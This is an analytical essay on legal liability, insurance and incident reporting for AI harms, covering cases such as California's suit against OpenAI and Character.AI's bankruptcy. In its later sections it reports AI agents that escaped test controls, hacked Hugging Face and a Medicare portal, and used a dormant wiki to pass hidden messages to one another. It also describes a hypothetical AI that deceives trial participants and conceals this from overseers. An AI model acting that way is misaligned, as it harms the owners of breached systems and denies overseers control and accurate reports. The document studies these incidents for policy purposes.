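The threat of damages doesn't deter a fraudster who uses a false name. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when the law should instead penalise a gatekeeper, meaning a party that could have refused to help the wrongdoer. Ordinary penalties must have failed to deter wrongdoers, and the gatekeeper must have too little reason of its own to turn them away. The gatekeeper must also be able to prevent the wrong reliably, which it can't do if the wrongdoer goes to a competitor. Finally, the law must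 be able to make the gatekeeper prevent it at a reasonable cost.

A developer that keeps an unusually capable hacking model on its own computers meets these conditions fairly well. It meets them less well once criminals can download a similar model. Kierans and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear power, where plant operators with inadequate security are liable for the harm that third parties cause as a result.

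Opponents of making AI companies liable think the criminal alone should answer for the crime. An opinion column in the conservative outlet RedState, *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), compares such liability to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. It also warns that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their competition with China. A practical objection is that criminals will look for a way around whatever the manufacturer does.

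The car comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. A car maker doesn't see a robbery committed with its car, but a developer that hosts its model receives every request and can stop answering.

The cost of gatekeeper liability to honest customers depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier identity check example, 97,902 honest customers and ten malicious ones got in. If each malicious customer did $1 million of harm and the developer had to pay for all of it, the developer would need to charge each honest customer about $102 more. Most would pay that for access worth $1,000 to them. If each malicious customer did $1 billion of harm, the extra charge would be about $102,000 and nobody would pay it, so liability would push the developer to withhold the model.

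Even $102 could exclude volunteers who maintain free software, whose work benefits many people who don't pay them. For ordinary frauds, negligence therefore seems the better rule for gatekeepers. The developer would pay if it skipped a reasonable check or ignored what its reviewers had seen, but not merely because a criminal got past reasonable checks.

### Bars and gun makers

Many American states let people injured by a drunk driver sue the bar that served the driver. A 2011 review by Rammohan, Hahn and colleagues found that these laws were associated with a median fall of 6.4 per cent in alcohol-related traffic deaths, with results ranging from 3.7 to 11.3 per cent across studies. A companion review of increased police enforcement of laws against serving drunk customers found only two studies, with inconsistent results.

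The states weren't chosen at random, so part of the fall may have other causes. A drunk customer also resembles a careless operator more than a malicious one, because he isn't trying to deceive the bartender, who can see his condition before pouring another drink. The evidence suggests that liability can make sellers more careful about customers whose danger they can observe. A developer would probably have less success with a customer who lies about his purpose.

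Congress took the opposite approach to guns in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes other people commit with their products. Exceptions include suits against dealers who sell to someone they should know is dangerous and against companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used the marketing exception to sue the rifle maker Remington, whose insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

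A similar shield for AI companies would protect developers that do no checks as well as those that check carefully. Without a statute, the outcome may vary by state, because some courts have protected gun makers even without one, while others have let cases proceed. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement over AI. They add that developers have publicly warned about misuse for years, which makes it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

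### Proving that the AI caused the harm

A victim has to show that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. Someone whose bank password was stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if they do, the fault could lie with the developer, a company that modified the model, or the operator. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this opacity consistently disadvantages claimants.

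Even with better records, victims may be unable to prove that a model caused their loss. Suppose 100 criminals attempt similar break-ins, each of which would cause a $1 million loss if it succeeded. Forty would succeed without a certain model, and 60 succeed with it. The model is responsible for 20 of the 60 break-ins, but nobody can tell which 20, so each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that it made the difference. The law normally requires a victim to show that this is more likely than not, so all 60 claims fail and the developer pays nothing for the $20 million of harm its model caused.

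If the model were better and 85 break-ins succeeded, it would be responsible for 45 of them, or 53 per cent. All 85 victims could then win, and the developer would pay $85 million for $45 million of harm. Under a fairer rule, the developer would pay each victim in proportion to the chance that the model caused the break-in. California's Supreme Court did something similar in 1980, when it divided liability for a harmful pregnancy drug among its makers by market share. That chance is difficult to estimate, though, and both sides would hire experts to argue about it.

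Records help with the simpler cases. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends keeping logs of prompts, outputs, model versions and human reviews in case of a dispute. A careless company might prefer not to keep evidence against itself. Courts could remove that temptation by presuming that a company caused the harm if it lacks the logs without good reason.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

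The lawsuits in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting raise the question of whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that this exception shouldn't apply to it.

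OpenAI rightly notes that a therapist is trained to assess patients and knows each one well, while the company handles millions of conversations. But its reviewers read this user's conversations, which brings the company closer to a therapist's position.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. Nobody knows whether the police would have acted on a report made when OpenAI banned the account, or whether their action would have had any effect eight months later.

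A product liability claim could avoid the question of warning. Its success would depend on whether a better-designed ChatGPT would have refused to give the help with weapons that Mother Jones reported, and whether a refusal would have prevented any of the deaths. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, go ahead, according to Dickinson Wright.

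American law also sometimes holds people liable for carelessly doing a protective task they took on voluntarily, and this could apply to OpenAI's failed check for returning users. If courts held developers liable for a failed check but not for having no check, lawyers might advise developers not to build one. Courts can avoid this by treating the check as part of the reasonable care they expect from every large developer.

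### European law from December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't negligent. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

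A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Contracts can't remove an injured person's rights under the directive, so a "solely responsible" clause would only affect how companies split the cost among themselves.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. Businesses in the position of PocketOS or Hugging Face therefore couldn't claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially, including some open-weight models.

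The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but abandoned the plan in early 2025. A person suing a careless operator over something other than a defective product still has to rely on national law, and the rules on proof differ between countries.

### North American courts and the senators' bills

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, which the airline's policy didn't allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though another page had the correct policy.

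The tribunal awarded only about 800 Canadian dollars, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, its reasoning is hard to fault, because Air Canada chose to put the chatbot in front of customers and could check its answers against the policy more easily than each passenger could.

American hacking law has a gap for careless operators. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access without authorisation and lets victims sue over losses of at least $5,000. A malicious operator who tells an agent to break into a system plainly intends the access, but a company whose agent breaks in unexpectedly may not have intended it. Senators have proposed several ways to make developers and operators pay for harm.

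| Proposal | When the developer is liable | When the operator is liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley, 2025) | Its product has a design flaw, lacks adequate warnings, breaks an express promise or is unreasonably dangerous | It substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
| Draft Trump America AI Act (Blackburn, March 2026) | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | The same two cases |
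| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy, October 2026) | It knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage |

The AI LEAD Act puts most of the burden on developers, judging by FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A clinic that gave an unmodified agent far too many permissions might escape liability under the Act, even though the clinic could have prevented the harm most easily. Blackburn's draft has the same weakness. But it would let victims recover from either the developer or the operator when both contributed to the harm, and would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

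Hawley and Murphy's bill comes closest to covering both careless developers and careless operators. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could face criminal as well as civil liability, and that state attorneys general could sue to block offenders. The bill doesn't make developers liable for every crime, so the getaway-car comparison is unfair. But it covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that sends a diagnosis to the wrong family.

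Dickinson Wright noted on 9 November that the United States still had no federal statute on liability for AI agents. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a wider duty to take reasonable precautions but hadn't publicly defined "reasonable".

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape before the attack, and later gave investigators little beyond public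 information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

California makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

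A nuisance claim suits this kind of danger because the state can ask a judge to stop conduct that threatens many people, without waiting for each of them to suffer a loss and sue. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, and their severity will matter a great deal.

The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but in its published account OpenAI credits its own internal alert of 19 July. The difference bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

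According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. Under the tugboat ruling, a practice can be careless even when the whole industry follows it. But if the best available precautions still fail at every lab, OpenAI would have a stronger argument that the incidents don't prove carelessness.

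California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if a court counted misleading statements instead. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted individual marketing communications, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million.

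An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more than the penalties. A judge would have to decide how much isolation and monitoring a test needs, and Ball wanted to avoid courts setting this kind of standard. The judge could appoint an independent expert to propose the order's terms and check that OpenAI follows them.

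## Making sure the responsible party can pay

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but can't collect more than the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that this limit also weakens the company's reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a developer worth $100 million runs a 0.1 per cent risk each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $1 million precaution would halve that risk.

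| | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The developer | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The precaution would benefit society by five times its cost, but the developer doesn't take it because it would be spending $1 million to save itself $50,000. The developer also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because full coverage would cost at least $10 million a year, nearly all of it for losses the developer would never have to pay.

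Under strict liability, the developer would need about $2 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $1 billion would be enough, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution removes its whole 0.1 per cent risk of liability instead of half. Richer companies face the same problem with larger disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay.

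### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An AI company can also lose its ability to pay within a few years. Investors valued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot platform Character.AI, at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets*. Parents in several states then sued, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and led some to take their own lives. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, Mint reported.

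Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company blamed its legal costs but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even at peak revenue, those two costs would have produced a loss of about $4.2 million a month, roughly half of the $8 million to $9 million it was losing. Actual revenue was lower, so the business itself accounted for a larger share of the loss. The reported figures don't list legal costs separately, so the exact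 share can't be calculated.

The lawsuits also put off potential buyers. According to the National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*, the company's investment banker approached 28 of them before the bankruptcy filing, and they liked the product but not the litigation. Legal claims can therefore reduce the money available to pay them.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, had already agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' cases (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). By October, Character.AI had preliminary settlements with five families (CNA, *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*). Google's involvement probably matters a great deal to these families because Google can pay.

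Other claimants are in a weaker position. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company. Kentucky and Pennsylvania, which have sued over the chatbots' behavior, may still be able to get court orders against unlawful conduct, but they could be unable to collect any money judgments they win.

The company plans to sell its platform to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, for $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). In a second sale, Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a permanent licence to the technology. A court in Delaware was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Together the sales would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the lowest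 estimate of the company's liabilities, and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid from that money first.

Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney has also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times what it would pay for the licence. Creditors have no claim on that money, which is pay for future work by employees who were free to leave. Creditors can at least sell an oil company's wells, but an AI company's most valuable asset may be its staff, who can all take jobs elsewhere before a court has heard the first claim. The judge did not approve the releases from legal liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, though the releases may come up again.

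### Bonds for Texas oil producers

The operator of a spent oil well has to plug it so that oil and salt water don't leak into the groundwater, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. Until the early 2000s, many producers in Texas could pay a small yearly fee instead of providing any financial security. The state then required them to post a bond, a guarantee that the state could draw on if they failed to clean up. A producer could cover all its wells with one bond, which was $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Most producers got their bonds from an insurer, which could charge risky producers more or refuse to cover them.

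*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), by the economist Judson Boomhower, uses state records to track producers' output and environmental performance as the rule took effect. It also compares small producers with large ones, which had less reason to change their behavior because they could already pay for their own clean-up.

An early version of his paper estimated that about 6 per cent of producers left the industry immediately. They were mostly small firms, which were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest 20 per cent produced as much as before. Larger companies with better records took over most of the production that small firms gave up. Small producers also left fewer wells unplugged and broke fewer water protection rules.

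The Texas case is good evidence that a modest bond can drive out companies whose business depended on not paying for the damage they caused. Some careful producers probably left too, because they couldn't afford the bond. The approach transfers fairly well to an AI vendor whose agents sometimes delete a customer's records, since insurers can learn what such accidents usually cost. It transfers less well to a developer that might cause a $10 billion disaster, because Texas knew the cost of plugging a well from thousands of old ones, and nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

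### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants the law to require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough of their own money. The developer would then have to convince someone who gains nothing from an early launch. Compulsory insurance also helps with foreign developers, because victims could collect from a local insurer even if they couldn't enforce a judgment against a developer with no assets in their country, a problem Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024).

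An insurance requirement helps only if the required cover is high enough. The $100 million developer would need about $1.9 billion of cover before the savings from a lower premium and a lower risk to its own assets matched the $1 million cost of the precaution. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources disputed that figure. With a $300 million policy, the precaution would save the developer in the example only about $200,000 a year.

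Insurers have also been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A clinic could therefore have a general liability policy that doesn't cover its AI booking agent. Policies also normally exclude harm that the policyholder intends, so a malicious operator's insurance usually won't compensate his victims. A law requiring insurance would have to specify which exclusions it allows.

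### Whether insurers would enforce care

An insurer can make a company more careful by inspecting it and charging it less if it takes good precautions. But if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has bought the $1 million precaution, the premium is the same either way, and a fully covered developer no longer has even its original $50,000 incentive to buy it.

Two studies of older kinds of insurance reached opposite results. After Michigan closed a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, owners had to rely on private insurance priced according to the condition of their tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) found that costly leaks fell by more than 20 per cent relative to nearby states that kept their public funds. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) found that American drivers between 1970 and 1998 became less careful once insured.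 They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2 per cent.

The difference probably comes from what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check a fuel tank's age and type of construction, and the owner can replace the tank to get a lower premium. A car insurer mostly learns about bad driving after a crash. AI systems share some features with both. An insurer can check whether an agent has narrow permissions, whether the backups work and whether a test machine that is supposed to be offline can load a website. Predicting whether a manager will ignore an alert would be much harder.

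Some specialists already inspect AI systems. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's model before covering it and can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected. This arrangement suits risks such as a chatbot starting to give wrong answers, but the assessment is much less useful for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

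Insurers of ordinary cyber risks often rely on what customers tell them. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel International Control Services' policy after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers said the company had falsely claimed to require a second login step on its servers. An inspection before Travelers sold the policy could have found the gap in time to prevent the attack.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little reason to make customers safer. An insurer can protect itself more cheaply by raising the price, capping the payout or refusing cover. If it pays for research into safer methods, its competitors can use the results. So a law that relies on insurers should also require inspections and make the insured company pay the first part of any loss itself. For a developer worth $100 million,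 that part might be $20 million, a serious loss but not enough to bankrupt it.

### The nuclear pool

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Each nuclear power site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any site costs more than that, all the operators contribute. Each owes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors covered, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion. The industry isn't liable for anything above that total, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

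The operators have never had to contribute to the second layer. Private insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the first layer, so nobody has tested whether the operators would pay after a much larger accident.

A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If six developers had to raise $16 billion, each would owe about $2.7 billion. A disaster caused by one company's model could also frighten investors away from the other five just when those companies had to pay.

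Weil objects mainly to the cap. He argues that engineers know how to run a reactor safely but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A cap makes sense for compensating victims but weakens deterrence. In the example, if the law capped the developer's liability at $1 billion, nine-tenths of the harm would not affect its decisions, even if it became rich enough to pay for all of it.

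In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) criticises how the government used to price its own protection for nuclear reactors. It charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully.

### Making developers pay for one another

Friedman proposes that if an AI developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the other developers would have to cover the rest of the damages, with no cap on the total. Friedman bases this on the state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's customers by charging the surviving insurers. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI.

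The $100 million developer would still save only $50,000 by taking the precaution. Its competitors would save $4.95 million, because they would owe the remaining $9.9 billion if the disaster happened. If nine competitors shared the bill equally, each would save $550,000. None of them would buy the $1 million precaution alone, but any two could split the cost and save more than they spent. The competitors could also refuse to share safety tools or emergency funds with a developer that took no precautions.

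American reactor operators have done something similar. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose teams inspect members' plants. They were motivated partly by Price-Anderson and partly by the risk that another accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. They also rarely compete for the same customers. An AI developer would be much more reluctant to let a competitor's engineers see its unreleased models, and competitors with the power to demand safety changes might use it to slow down a newcomer. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law, but that would make such abuse harder to stop. Outside inspectors could instead examine every developer's models and report the safety findings without revealing trade secrets.

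Shared liability could also make a developer less careful if it expects competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge competitors only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has, which leaves that developer's incentive to be careful no weaker than under ordinary law. Friedman also considers charging competitors earlier when a bankruptcy would disrupt important safety work, and having the responsible developer repay the money over time. But every failing developer would claim its safety work was important.

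The formula for dividing the bill has a weakness similar to the one Trout found in the nuclear fees, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than how careful it is. A developer that halves its risk but keeps the same computers and customers would pay almost the same share. The formula would have to include inspection results to reward that reduction in risk.

### Charging for the risk in advance

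Trout proposes that the government insure the largest risks itself and charge developers before anything goes wrong. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a set level of computing power, based on the run's estimated risk. In one example, a precaution would reduce the fee from $10 million to $5 million, so the developer would buy it. The incentive works even for a disaster that would bankrupt everyone, because the developer has already paid.

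The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate the chances. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how often others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

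score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

If 30 per cent of experts put a risk at 1 in 1,000, and the average prediction was that 20 per cent would, that answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. If only 10 per cent had given it, it would score ln(10/20), or about −0.69. People who hold an opinion tend to predict that it is more common than other people do, so each expects to score best by answering honestly, provided most others are honest too.

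Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk to reduce their fees. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, making sure most respondents are independent, and fining developers heavily for colluding. The fees could fund safety research, with the government adding more money to projects that many developers support.

The scoring rewards experts for honest estimates, but these can still be wrong, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. If the experts put the risk ten times too low, the precaution would reduce the fee by only $500,000, and the developer wouldn't buy it. A fee for each training run also doesn't reward care after training, when the developer decides who may use the model and how closely to monitor them. A yearly renewal based on inspections would help with that. Trout accepts that the scoring and funding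 methods need more testing.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make the developer pay when an accident reveals a much larger danger. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 people, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

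- Ordinary damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- Expected harm from the catastrophe: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion
- Punitive damages for each person: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

While it still exists and a court can still collect, the developer pays for the risk it took. The July attack on Hugging Face might qualify for such a payment if a court decided the agents could easily have done far more damage.

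Liability for near misses can also give a developer too poor to pay for a catastrophe a reason to take precautions, provided near misses are common enough. Suppose the $100 million developer has a 2 per cent yearly chance of a near miss that would cost it everything, and its $1 million precaution halves that chance too. The precaution now saves it another $1 million a year, enough to pay for itself. But this assumes that near misses are 20 times as common as the catastrophe and that victims win every case. Weil concedes that his proposal fails if a disaster is likely to come without warning.

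The constitutional objection to Weil's award is serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Weil's $2 billion award is 200 times the ordinary damages; at nine times, it would be $90 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case, and Weil's award is for harm that hasn't happened to anyone.

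Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against an AI developer. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, and that some precedents allow punitive damages at high multiples of compensatory damages. However, a legislature can't change the due process limit on those multiples.

Trout adds that juries would estimate catastrophic risk inconsistently, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of improving safety. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such estimates, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That is a good reply to the complaint that the estimates are difficult, but it doesn't address their inconsistency. A developer can't plan around an award that might be $20 million from one jury and $2 billion from another.

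### Comparing the remedies

The table shows how much each remedy would save the $100 million developer if it took the $1 million precaution.

| Remedy | Yearly saving to the developer | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $50,000 | The developer can't pay for most of the harm |
| Compulsory insurance of $300 million | About $200,000, if the premium reflects the precaution | Insurers may not sell enough cover or check for care |
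| Nuclear-style pool with $500 million of insurance | About $300,000, on the same condition | The cap leaves the worst losses to the public |
| Shared residual liability | $50,000, plus $4.95 million for its competitors | Competitors may be unable to inspect the developer, or may abuse the power to |
| State insurance with risk-priced fees | $5 million, if the experts are right | Nobody can check the estimates |
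| Punitive damages for near misses | About $1 million, if near misses are 20 times as common as the catastrophe | Courts would probably reduce the award |

Only the state fee and the near-miss damages make the precaution worth buying for the developer, and the fee is easier to defend in court. A government could start by requiring insurance up to the amount that insurers will sell and charging a fee for the risk above it. The fee could be low at first, since the estimates are so uncertain, as long as a developer that passes a demanding inspection pays noticeably less. The clinic with the booking agent would probably need only an ordinary policy that covers the agent, and its insurer could ask to see a working backup before selling the policy.

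## Reporting incidents and testing the arrangement

Insurers can price only the risks they know about, and regulators can fix a rule only after they learn that it has failed. Catastrophes are too rare for them to learn much from, so they have to learn mostly from small failures and near misses, which did little harm but could easily have done far more. If a clinic's booking agent drafts a text that would send a diagnosis to the wrong family, and the receptionist happens to catch it, every clinic with the same product needs to know.

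OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident that the company handled well. A model trained for very long tasks, which some staff could use, failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests hadn't caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access.

### Why bad news doesn't travel

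Often somebody knows about a problem, but acting on it would cause a delay. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

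A company may also decide that an incident doesn't need to be disclosed. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI knew about this but didn't disclose it, and later said that the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company has admitted some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

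Like OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that as long as reporting is voluntary, a company that discloses details attracts more scrutiny than one that withholds them.

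### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government gave parliament in November.

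| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
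| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The portal stayed open to the same attack for 88 days. OpenAI apparently didn't notice the breach for 54 of those days, and found it only by reviewing billions of old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. For another 29 days it knew and didn't tell the portal's owner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". That could justify delaying a public announcement, but it's a poor reason not to warn the one organisation that could fix the vulnerability.

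OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

The government was slow too. Its systems missed the break-in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate the failure (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Services Australia rated the impact as low, which was reasonable given the data involved, but it was unusual that an AI agent had done it. A developer should telephone a named duty officer as well as sending an email, and the agency should have such an officer on duty at weekends.

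### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena explain that the three laws use the same definition, which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

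The EU AI Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and for providers of high-risk systems. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives some of the deadlines for general-purpose models, which come from a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Standard Intelligence gives the deadlines for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
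|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
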